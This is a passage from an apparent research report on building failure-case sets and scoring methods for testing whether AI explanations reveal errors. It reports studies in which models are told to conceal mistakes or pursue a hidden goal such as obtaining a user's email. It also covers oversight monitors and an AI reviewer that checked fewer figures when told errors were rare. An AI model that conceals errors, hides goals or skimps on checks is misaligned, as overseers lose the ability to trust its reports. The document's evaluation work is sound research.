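The most direct evidence that admitting known violations differs from catching sincere mistakes comes from Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*. They trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which it gave an answer and then truthfully said whether that answer was wrong. One version practiced admitting wrong answers that the original model never gave. Another practiced on mistakes that the original model had actually made. The researchers then showed both versions new wrong answers and asked whether they were correct:

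| What the model practiced admitting | Rejected wrong answers it would never give | Rejected its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it never gave | 89% | 27% |
| Its own mistakes | 89% | 47% |

Researchers trained two versions of a model to admit errors, one on its own mistakes and the other on wrong answers it never gave. Both still accepted more than half of their own mistakes as correct. Practicing on real mistakes probably helped, but it did not carry over well to deliberate deception. In another test, the researchers gave the model a right or wrong answer, told it to defend that answer and conceal any mistake, and later asked whether it had been truthful. The version trained on its own mistakes confessed only 5 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the version trained on wrong answers it never gave, the difference was 48 points,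 and that version was also much better at admitting to a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address.

The version that was better at admitting deception was worse at recognizing its own mistakes. Practicing on wrong answers the model never gave also reduced its accuracy. On new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, the version trained this way was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own mistakes. The study covers only one model, and most of the results come from a single training run.

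Neither Chaurasia and colleagues nor OpenAI tested known violations and sincere mistakes on the same tasks. Their combined results suggest that self-reports reveal errors the model can already recognize, such as a made-up source, a missed word count or a trick that fooled a grader. In the aorta example, a model that had invented a heart scan might admit that the patient's notes contain no scan. A model that had followed the referral note might not know that the note influenced it. A model that had misread the gap in blood pressure as normal could honestly report that it had considered all the evidence and found no mistake.

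## How should a set of failure cases be built?

The best source of failures depends on the test. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can mislead the model with a cue, so that they know what caused the error. To test whether readers or the model can find an error, they need mistakes the model makes on its own. To learn which kinds of flaw readers notice, they can write flaws into an explanation.

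Failure cases from any source will include some correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. The set also needs comparable cases that the model answered correctly, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a feature of the explanations is a sign of error.

### Four sources of failures

In the torn-aorta example, researchers could obtain a flawed case in four ways:

| Source | Aorta example | What researchers know | What it distorts | Best use |
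|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Collect a model's diagnoses and keep the wrong ones | How often the model errs in ordinary use | Little, but errors are scarce and their causes unknown | Detection by readers, self-report |
| Questions a model missed | Keep patients that some model misdiagnosed | That the question can trip a model | How often models err, and how they compare | Self-report of mistakes the model repeats |
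| Induced errors | Add a note saying "probably a heart attack" | What caused the error | The cause is more obvious than usual | Faithfulness |
| Planted flaws | Write "a gap of 40 is normal" into the explanation | Where the flaw is and what kind it is | The flaw played no part in the model's answer | Which flaws readers notice |

Natural errors are most like the errors an overseer will meet, and they come with the model's own explanations. Shen and colleagues collected their chains of thought this way. But a model that is right 98% of the time has to answer 10,000 questions to produce 200 errors, and researchers then have to infer the cause of each one.

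Hint experiments such as Young's induce errors. Good results with obvious cues may not carry over to ordinary errors, whose causes are harder for a model to report. Induced errors also suit tests of whether a model reports breaking an instruction, but a test of sincere mistakes needs wrong answers that the model believes are correct.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues tested AI judges on planted flaws. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer and a flawed version of it, rate how subtle the flaw was, and rewrite obvious flaws up to three times. The 2,092 pairs also come in a polished version and in a version where the flawed answer is about twice as long, which shows whether style or length sways a judge. When a different model wrote the flaws, the judges' scores changed, but their rankings stayed similar for invented facts, reversed logic and overclaiming. Planted flaws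 are therefore better for comparing judges than for estimating how many real flaws a judge will catch.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test from Google, shows how to build a set of failure cases from questions that a model missed. Its questions are easy for people. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

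The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each question, changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture but not the skill required. Again they kept only variants that had tripped a model. This gave them 315 families of five questions, which they filtered further:

| Check | Families left |
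|---|---|
| Models had missed every question in the family | 315 |
| At least three of four people solved the original question | 251 |
| Reviewers found no serious problem with the wording, answer key, grading or variants | 136 |

The reviewers rejected 46% of the families that had passed the human test. Kelly and colleagues then dropped one question from each remaining family, which left 544 questions.

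Eighteen newer models each answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged 86% on a stricter score, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

To calculate the stricter score, the researchers take the number of right answers in six runs, c, and work out the chance that four runs drawn at random are all right:

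chance = (ways to choose 4 of the c right runs) ÷ (ways to choose 4 of the 6 runs)

| Right answers in six runs | Chance that four drawn runs are all right |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/15 |
| 3 or fewer | 0 |

The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong run out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3. This widens small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the stricter score.

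In a study of explanations, repeated runs are most useful for separating persistent failures from intermittent ones. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model missed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it missed in only some. The persistent failures matter more here because asking the model again won't reveal them.

*Humanity's First Exam* does not test explanations. The grader saw only the model's final response, not its reasoning, so researchers would have to ask for explanations. The questions are also too easy for some tests with human readers, because anyone who can see a picture of mugs will count them and ignore the explanation. Researchers could hide the picture from readers, or use the questions to test self-report, where the model has to find its own mistake.

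### Questions chosen by a model's errors

Suppose two models each miss 10 of 100 questions, and both miss 4 of the same questions. On a set made from the first model's 10 errors, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 6, although they are equally accurate on the full 100.

Using a panel of models reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) considers benchmarks that keep a question if, for example, fewer than half of a panel answer it correctly. One model's result usually makes no difference, because the other models' results already determine whether the question is kept. When it does make a difference, the question is kept only if that model gets it wrong. Being on the panel can therefore lower a model's score on the final set but never raise it.

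On a set of coding tasks, this lowered a panel member's score by 4.07 percentage points when the panel had 8 models and by 0.39 points when it had 96. Asking for new answers did not remove the whole penalty. About a third of it remained when Li scored the models on the same tasks in a prompt format that had not been used to choose the tasks. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, other models in that line were also penalized, losing 0.66 points relative to comparable models from other lines.

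Filtering with a single model can distort a test much more. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 models in turn to remove easy items from four datasets. The models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and models built on the same base model as the filter did especially badly. Human annotators also disagreed on an unusually large share of the remaining items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable answers.

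*Humanity's First Exam* used answers from evaluated models in the final review of its questions and in choosing which variant to drop from each family. None of the seven models that the researchers used earlier, while writing the questions, is among the 18 in the main results, but related models are. Three of the seven came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, whose models took the top two places in the main results. Li's 0.66-point effect is not much smaller than the 1-point gap between the best OpenAI and Google models on single tries. Li studied coding tasks and a different selection rule, so this is only a reason for caution about close rankings.

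To compare how models explain their errors, researchers can use models outside the comparison to choose the questions. Or they can give every model the same large pool of questions and study both each model's own errors and the errors all the models share. Li also recommends that benchmarks name the panel, state the exact rule, keep every model's result on every question, and report each panel member separately.

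### Step 1: Decide what the set is for and what counts as wrong

The set's purpose determines both which source to use and which failures to include. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, 5,823 runs failed, about 95% of them with a wrong answer. In the rest, the model refused, ran out of space or hit a technical fault. Refusals and other non-answers lowered Claude Opus 5.5's stricter score from 67.4% to 63.0%. That drop matters for reliability, but a refusal does not belong in a set for testing explanations because it contains no answer to explain.

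Researchers should also record how wrong each answer is. In 40% of the cases where a model missed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. An explanation that counts seven mugs when there are eight is probably harder to fault than one that counts three.

A sensible prediction can turn out to be wrong, so for questions about the future, experts would also have to judge which answer the evidence supported at the time.

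### Step 2: Run each model several times

Running a model several times on each question shows whether an error is persistent or occasional. Researchers who pick questions because a model missed them once should use new runs to estimate how often it fails, since some of the original misses will have happened by chance. They should keep the explanation from every run, because the best comparison is between explanations for right and wrong answers to the same question.

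Induced errors also need repeated runs without the cue. Suppose a model picks option B in 20% of runs without a note and in 50% of runs with a note saying that a professor favors B. Up to 40% of the B answers given with the note (20 ÷ 50) would have occurred without it. An explanation that leaves out the professor could be faithful in those cases.

### Step 3: Check the answer key

Even a small number of mistakes in the key can make up a large share of a model's apparent errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 20 of them, and the models answer those 20 correctly:

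| Accuracy on the other 980 questions | Real errors | Right answers marked wrong | Share of apparent errors that are not errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Published audits have found that a large share of apparent model failures involve flawed benchmark items. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 programming tasks that one model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, even though three experts had vetted every task when OpenAI built the benchmark. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks and found that for most of them, over half of the models' failures came from bad questions or answer keys. In one question,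 someone has 14 bags of cookies and the model must give the number of bags, but the official answer was 2.

An error in the answer key is especially harmful in a test of explanations. It makes a right answer with a sound explanation look like a wrong answer with a convincing one, which is the case that worries overseers most. Readers who accept the answer will seem to have been misled.

Vendrow and colleagues looked at every question that at least one model had missed. This finds most problems efficiently, but it overlooks bad questions where every model's answer matches the key. Researchers should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

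Results from many models can suggest which answer keys to check first. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models and seven benchmarks to search for questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones. An AI model that weighed several other models' opinions judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key.

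Sets with planted flaws need this check too. Land and Bikel found pairs in which the answer key marked one response as better only because the other contained a deliberate error, although the flawed response was more detailed and arguably better overall.

### Step 4: Match each failure with a right answer

Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Such hedging would help a reader only if the models hedge less when they are right. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this is so, because they did not label any right answers.

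The closest match for a wrong answer is a right answer that the same model gave to the same question in another run. Different readers should judge the two, since anyone who saw both would know that at least one was wrong.

Persistent errors have no such match, but variants of the question can supply one. Among the 12 best models on *Humanity's First Exam*, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any failed run, depending on the model, had failures on only one question. The model answered the other three correctly every time.

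When questions have no variants, researchers can match them by difficulty, measured by how many models outside the comparison answer them correctly. Human difficulty is a poor substitute. Kelly and colleagues found that, across 19 categories, the categories that were hard for people tended to be easy for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. A study of human readers should also match on human difficulty, because a reader who can solve the problem may not need the explanation.

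If explanations of wrong answers are longer, readers may seem to detect errors when they are only reacting to length. Matching explanations on length guards against this mistake. But an overseer could use length as a real warning sign, so researchers should report results both with and without matching.

Palod and colleagues offer a useful design for showing the cases to readers. Each person judged eight answers. Four were the same for everyone, which allows a fair comparison between types of explanation, and the researchers drew the other four at random so that the results would not depend on a few handpicked problems. They made half of the eight answers wrong because readers who accept everything look competent when a model rarely errs.

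### Step 5: Label the cause and location of each error

The location of an error is the first step where the reasoning goes wrong. Shen and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty steps in each unfaithful explanation, write a short note on the problem and say how confident they were. If the location is recorded, researchers can check whether a reader who rejected an answer had found the actual mistake.

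AI models can do some of the labeling. Claude Fable 5.2 labeled the wrong answers for *Humanity's First Exam* and attributed 73% of them to misreading a picture. Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases. The two models agreed less about behavior, with one reporting hedging in 19% of cases and the other in 13%. The labels also include 42 cases in which a model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. A reader could catch those errors without knowing the subject.

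A label such as "miscounted the objects" describes the model's mistake but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting the referral note in the aorta example. Natural errors are therefore a weak basis for testing faithfulness, even when people label them carefully.

Adding more models may not add more kinds of error. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) labeled 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Researchers who want variety may do better to add different kinds of questions.

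### Step 6: Hide correctness from raters

A rater who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for flaws in its explanation. Shen and colleagues told their annotators to ignore correctness, but it is safer not to tell raters whether an answer is correct. Raters should also not know which model wrote the explanation or how many of the answers are wrong.

Hiding the answer key makes errors harder to locate, so raters can work in two stages. They first rate the explanation without the key. Then they see the right answer, mark where the reasoning fails, and give a second rating without changing the first. The difference between the two ratings shows how much their judgment depended on knowing the answer.

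OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar order for checking a programming benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own opinion before they could consult an automated analysis. They judged 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while the automated review flagged 200, so the engineers were not simply repeating its results.

### Step 7: Hold items back and renew them

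Once researchers publish a test, its answers can end up in training data. OpenAI checked three companies' models and found that each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In a test of explanations, memorized answers raise accuracy and can also make the explanations of right answers less faithful, because a model that remembers an answer may write an argument that had no part in producing it.

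Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. They released or withheld each family of related questions as a whole, so that the public questions would not reveal close variants of the private ones. They also recommend adding new questions regularly. Keeping some old questions in each edition lets researchers compare results over time.

### Do these tests stop working as models improve?

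Mayne and colleagues argue that hint experiments and tests that look for mistakes in reasoning have a "vanishing signal problem". These tests rely on failures, so they have less to measure as models stop following misleading hints and making those mistakes. They note that Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable tests dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

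*Humanity's First Exam* partly supports them. The researchers selected its questions between May and July 2026 because leading models missed them, but by November the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. It gave only about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs, nearly all of them to about a dozen questions. The stricter score leaves more room for improvement but adds no errors to study, because the same roughly 73 answers account for the whole shortfall.

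One way to find more failures is to use harder tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model tested failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions, so failures are still plentiful in some areas. But the answer key is most likely to be wrong on questions that every model misses, and harder questions need more expert checkers. The failures may also differ from those ordinary users encounter.

Researchers can also keep inducing errors. In Young's experiment, explicit hints still changed about a third of the answers from 12 open-weight models. However, Cox and colleagues tried to steer a reasoning model by altering its activations, and this had almost no effect. Stronger cues are an option, but they will resemble ordinary causes of error even less. Researchers can always write more planted flaws, but these only test whether someone can find a flaw in a text.

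Mayne and colleagues address this by measuring how well explanations help someone predict the model's behavior, which works for right and wrong answers alike. This avoids the vanishing signal, but when wrong answers are rare, they have little effect on an average over all answers. Researchers should score every item and report the results for wrong answers separately. They will still need more questions as accuracy rises, because a smaller share of answers will be wrong.

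The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on any fixed set of failures, but it does not make failures less worth studying. When a model makes fewer mistakes, its explanations may not be any better at revealing those that remain. An overseer needs explanations less for catching errors where errors have almost disappeared.

The data from Mayne and colleagues could already support a separate report on errors. They used 1,000 pairs of related questions from each of their six public datasets with official answers. The best models get about a third of the questions wrong, so roughly 2,000 of the 6,000 pairs should begin with a wrong answer, which is enough to compare with the rest.

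This comparison would have to allow for unstable answers. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the maximum score for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It would achieve 91.0% of the possible improvement for Gemma 3 27B but only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, because Qwen's answers varied more between runs. If wrong answers are less stable than right ones, explanations of wrong answers will seem less informative even if they are just as faithful. Calculating this maximum score separately for right and wrong answers would show how much of any gap comes from instability.

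## Which scores should be reported?

An evaluation should report how often readers accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, both with and without the explanation. No single number can replace these four rates. If a score counts only missed errors, a reader who rejects every answer gets a perfect score. If it combines right and wrong answers, it changes with how often the model errs, even if these four rates stay the same.

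### A report for one model

Suppose a model answers 4,000 medical questions and gets 95% of them right. Researchers take all 200 wrong answers and a random 200 of the right ones. One group of readers judges these 400 answers without explanations, and a comparable group judges them with the model's explanations. The report could look like this:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3,800 (95%) | 200 (5%) |
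| Faithfulness (prediction score) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Soundness (explanations with no flaw) | 80% | 40% |
| Readers' mistakes, answer alone | 10% rejected | 50% accepted |
| Readers' mistakes, answer and explanation | 14% rejected | 30% accepted |
| Effect of the explanation per 1,000 answers in use | 38 more false alarms | 10 fewer misses |

Accuracy shows how common errors are, which matters for estimating what will happen in real use. It gives no information about the explanations.

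The faithfulness line uses the prediction score of Mayne and colleagues. The explanations provide 35% of the possible improvement in predicting the model when it is right but only 20% when it is wrong, so they are less informative when someone is trying to understand an error. Researchers should check whether the model's wrong answers are less stable before attributing this gap to the explanations.

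Flaws are three times as common in explanations of wrong answers (60%) as in explanations of right ones (20%), so finding a flaw is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. But checkers found no flaws in the explanations for 80 of the 200 wrong answers, and reading those explanations more closely would probably not help.

With explanations, readers accept 30% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, and reject 14% of the right answers instead of 10%. They become slightly stricter, but also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

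The last line applies these changes to 1,000 answers with a 5% error rate, so 50 are wrong and 950 are right. The explanations reduce misses from 25 to 15 and increase false alarms from 95 to 133. They are worth having if a missed error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a false alarm (38 more false alarms ÷ 10 fewer misses). A hospital would easily meet that condition for a possible torn aorta, where a false alarm means an extra scan and a miss may be fatal, but a quiz website probably would not.

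Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes the same approach to AI tools that save time but let more errors through. Lijo reports how harmful an error would have to be for the tool to stop being worthwhile, rather than assuming a level of harm, so that people who know their own stakes can decide. Evaluations often leave this harm out. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) reviewed 29 papers on using AI to select studies for systematic reviews. Five claimed to measure how much work the AI saved, but none of the five counted the harm from missing a study.

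### Why the answer alone is the right comparison

Without the answer-alone group, nobody could tell whether a miss rate of 30% was good or bad. Readers of this model's answers missed 50% of the errors without explanations and 30% with them, so the explanations helped. If readers of another model's answers missed 15% without explanations and 30% with them, the explanations would have doubled the misses.

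A single rate can also make harmless explanations look harmful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 54% of its wrong answers, but so did readers who saw only the answers.

The two groups should judge the same answers. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of the explanations. The same person should not judge an answer both with and without its explanation, because the first judgment would influence the second.

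### Scores that reward rejecting everything

A reader who rejects every answer has a miss rate of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, points out that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It recommends placing surprising but true statements beside the errors and scoring whether people leave the true statements alone.

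Such a score is unsafe as a target because a developer could lower readers' miss rate by training a model to make all its explanations look doubtful, including those for right answers. A doctor who then rejected every diagnosis of a heart attack would never miss a torn aorta that the model had mistaken for one, but would delay treatment for patients who were having heart attacks.

Other scores reward readers for accepting every answer. Palod and colleagues report F1, which in their study combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that readers accept. Half of the answers were right, so a reader who accepted every answer would score 0.667. All five groups scored lower than that, including the best group, which saw the full reasoning and scored 0.658.

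One alternative is to multiply the share of wrong answers that readers reject by the share of right answers that they accept. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a product of this kind to score how well a monitor can detect problems from a model's reasoning. Readers who reject everything or accept everything score zero, and readers who toss a coin score 0.25. For the invented model, the product rises from 0.45 (0.50 × 0.90) to 0.60 (0.70 × 0.86) when readers see the explanations. The product is a reasonable summary, but it ignores how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Researchers should also publish the four counts used to calculate it, so that others can calculate the scores they need.

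### From a balanced test to real use

Tests with readers often make half of the answers wrong, but a model in use may be wrong only 5% of the time. On the balanced set of 400 answers, explanations raise the share of correct judgments from 70% to 78%. At a 5% error rate, they lower it from 88% to 85%, because most answers are right and readers who see explanations reject more of those. Both results follow from the same miss and false-alarm rates.

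To convert results, researchers can apply the two rates to the error rate they expect. As Savage and colleagues found, physicians saw false logic in 65% of GPT-4's explanations for wrong diagnoses and 18% of those for right ones. If a model with the same rates were wrong 5% of the time, 10,000 answers would divide as follows:

| | Flaw found | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (500) | 325 | 175 |
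| Right answers (9,500) | 1,710 | 7,790 |
| Share that are wrong | 16% | 2% |

On a balanced test, 78% of the flagged answers would be wrong. Here only 16% are, although the physicians are equally good at spotting flaws. Just 2% of the unflagged answers are wrong, but these make up 35% of all the wrong answers.

Rejecting every flagged answer would mean rejecting about five right answers for each error caught. This pays only if a missed error costs at least five times as much as a false alarm. The general rule, simplified from a formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is to reject an answer when:

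likelihood ratio of the evidence > (right answers ÷ wrong answers) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With a 5% error rate, there are 19 right answers for each wrong one. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging an answer as wrong requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.9. If a miss is only twice as bad, the ratio must exceed 9.5. A flaw in GPT-4's reasoning has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, which is enough in the first case but not the second.

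False trust changes even more with the error rate. If e is the share of answers that are wrong:

false trust = (e × miss rate) ÷ [e × miss rate + (1 − e) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The readers who saw full reasoning in the study by Palod and colleagues had a miss rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If these stayed the same, the results for more accurate models would be:

| Model's accuracy | Miss rate | False trust | Wrong answers accepted, per 10,000 answers |
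|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 54% | 42% | 2,700 |
| 80% | 54% | 15% | 1,080 |
| 95% | 54% | 3.7% | 270 |
| 99% | 54% | 0.7% | 54 |

False trust falls from 42% to under 4% when the model's accuracy rises to 95%, even though readers are no better at catching errors. This figure helps someone decide whether to rely on an answer they have accepted, but it is a poor measure of the explanation because most of the improvement comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

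### Do readers stay alert when errors are rare?

These conversions assume that people behave the same way whether half of the answers are wrong or one in twenty is. Research on searching for rare targets suggests they often don't. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched medical images, simulated baggage and other pictures. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, but they were much more inclined to report that no target was present. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

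*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only one cell in ten was cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority vote of seven people did not lower the miss rate, and even seemed to raise it. If most people miss an error, a majority vote will usually miss it too.

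Research on automation is consistent with this. According to a summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automated system they were monitoring was less reliable.

Checking less can also be sensible. In an example from Lijo, finding an error takes 5 minutes of checking on average, fixing it takes 10, and leaving it in wastes 600. If 10% of drafts contain an error, a person who minimizes the total time will miss about 8% of the errors. If 1% of drafts contain one, the same person will miss about 85%, because long checks rarely find anything.

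AI reviewers may react similarly. Lijo told one that errors in a set of business briefs were ten times rarer than they were. The reviewer checked two of the figures in a brief instead of all nine, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

None of these studies tested people reading explanations of AI answers, and the size of the effect depends on the task. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each judgment whether they had been right. They also describe classification tasks without such feedback in which people began to see rare targets more often. Overseers frequently get no immediate feedback, so researchers can't assume that the miss rate will rise.

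False trust may barely change even if the miss rate rises sharply. Suppose the model is 95% accurate and the readers of full reasoning became less suspicious, rejecting 5% of right answers instead of 25%. If their ability to tell right from wrong, measured by d′, stayed the same, their miss rate would rise from 54% to about 86%, but false trust would rise only from 3.7% to 4.5%.

The best check is to give some readers a realistic mix in which about 5% of the answers are wrong. A group that makes 1,000 judgments will see about 50 errors, which is enough to detect a change this large. Overseers may also be able to keep readers alert by adding known errors to the answers they check. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabeled images but varied their share of the images that came with feedback. Raising that share from 20% to 50% made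 people miss fewer cancerous cells but raise more false alarms.

### Ranking answers without a cutoff

Readers' willingness to reject answers can change, so a measure that does not depend on it is useful. Researchers can ask readers to rate how suspicious each answer seems from 0 to 100, instead of asking for a yes or no. A lower cutoff for rejection catches more errors but also rejects more right answers. The ROC curve plots the share of wrong answers rejected against the share of right answers rejected at every cutoff.

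The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. As *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) notes, AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it can be used to compare models with different error rates.

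AUROC can be misleading when an overseer has time to review only a few answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that, for a given error rate, AUROC reflects the share of errors caught, averaged over every amount of review from none of the answers to all of them. Most of those amounts may be far more than the overseer can manage.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Detector A puts 25 of the errors at the very top of its list and ranks the other 25 at random. Detector B places every error among the more suspicious half of the answers but can't narrow it down further. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but they catch very different numbers of errors:

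| Answers reviewed, most suspicious first | Errors caught with A | Errors caught with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 5 |
| 525 | 38 | 50 |

An overseer who can review 50 answers should choose A, and one who can review about half of them should choose B. Researchers should therefore report both AUROC and the share of errors caught at one or two realistic amounts of review.

### How many errors are enough?

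The precision of a miss rate depends on the number of wrong answers that readers judge, not on the size of the whole test. The usual 95% margin, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for model evaluations, is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the miss rate and n is the number of wrong answers. The margin is widest when p is 50%:

| Wrong answers | Margin at a 50% miss rate | Questions needed at 95% accuracy | Questions needed at 99% accuracy |
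|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 7 points | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 385 | 5 points | 7,700 | 38,500 |

Differences between groups are less certain than the rates themselves. For the invented model, the 20-point fall in the miss rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the explanations almost certainly helped readers catch errors. The 4-point rise in false alarms has a margin of about 6 points, so it could be chance. This also makes it uncertain how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for the explanations to break even. The ratio could be anywhere from close to zero to about 10.

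Comparing the two groups answer by answer reduces the uncertainty, because errors that one group finds hard to notice tend to be hard for the other too. If the groups' judgments of the same answers had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the fall in the miss rate would shrink from 9 points to about 7.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Oversampling the errors means including all 200 errors but only 200 of the 3,800 right answers. Each group of readers then makes 400 judgments instead of 4,000. The model still has to answer all 4,000 questions to produce the 200 errors.

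Oversampling does not distort the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, because each uses only one kind of answer. Scores that mix right and wrong answers need reweighting. Each right answer in the sample represents 19 in the full set (3,800 ÷ 200), so it should count 19 times and each wrong answer once. In the sample, 60% of the explanations have no flaw, but reweighting gives 78%, the true rate for all 4,000 answers. For readers who saw explanations, reweighting lowers the false-trust score from 26% to 1.8%.

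Reweighting works only if researchers know how likely each answer was to enter the sample. If they collect questions that earlier models missed and do not record how many they discarded, they cannot estimate how often readers would miss errors in ordinary use, though they can still compare readers with and without explanations on those questions.

Including 1,000 right answers in the sample instead of 200 would reduce the margin of error on the change in false alarms from 6 points to 3. But only one answer in six would then be wrong, and readers might become less alert.

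### Several runs of the same question

Running a model five times on each question produces more wrong answers, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence. If the model makes the same mistake each time, a reader who misses it once would probably miss it in the other runs too. A common approximation for the effective number of answers is:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here m is the number of wrong answers per question and r is the correlation between readers' judgments of answers to the same question. Suppose 385 wrong answers come from 77 questions, with five from each:

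| Correlation | Effective number of errors | Margin at a 50% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385 | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 128 | 9 points |
| 1 | 77 | 11 points |

Treating related answers as independent can make results look much more precise than they are. In one test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Clustered standard errors correct for this, and free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate them for model comparisons. Researchers should make the same correction when each reader judges several answers.
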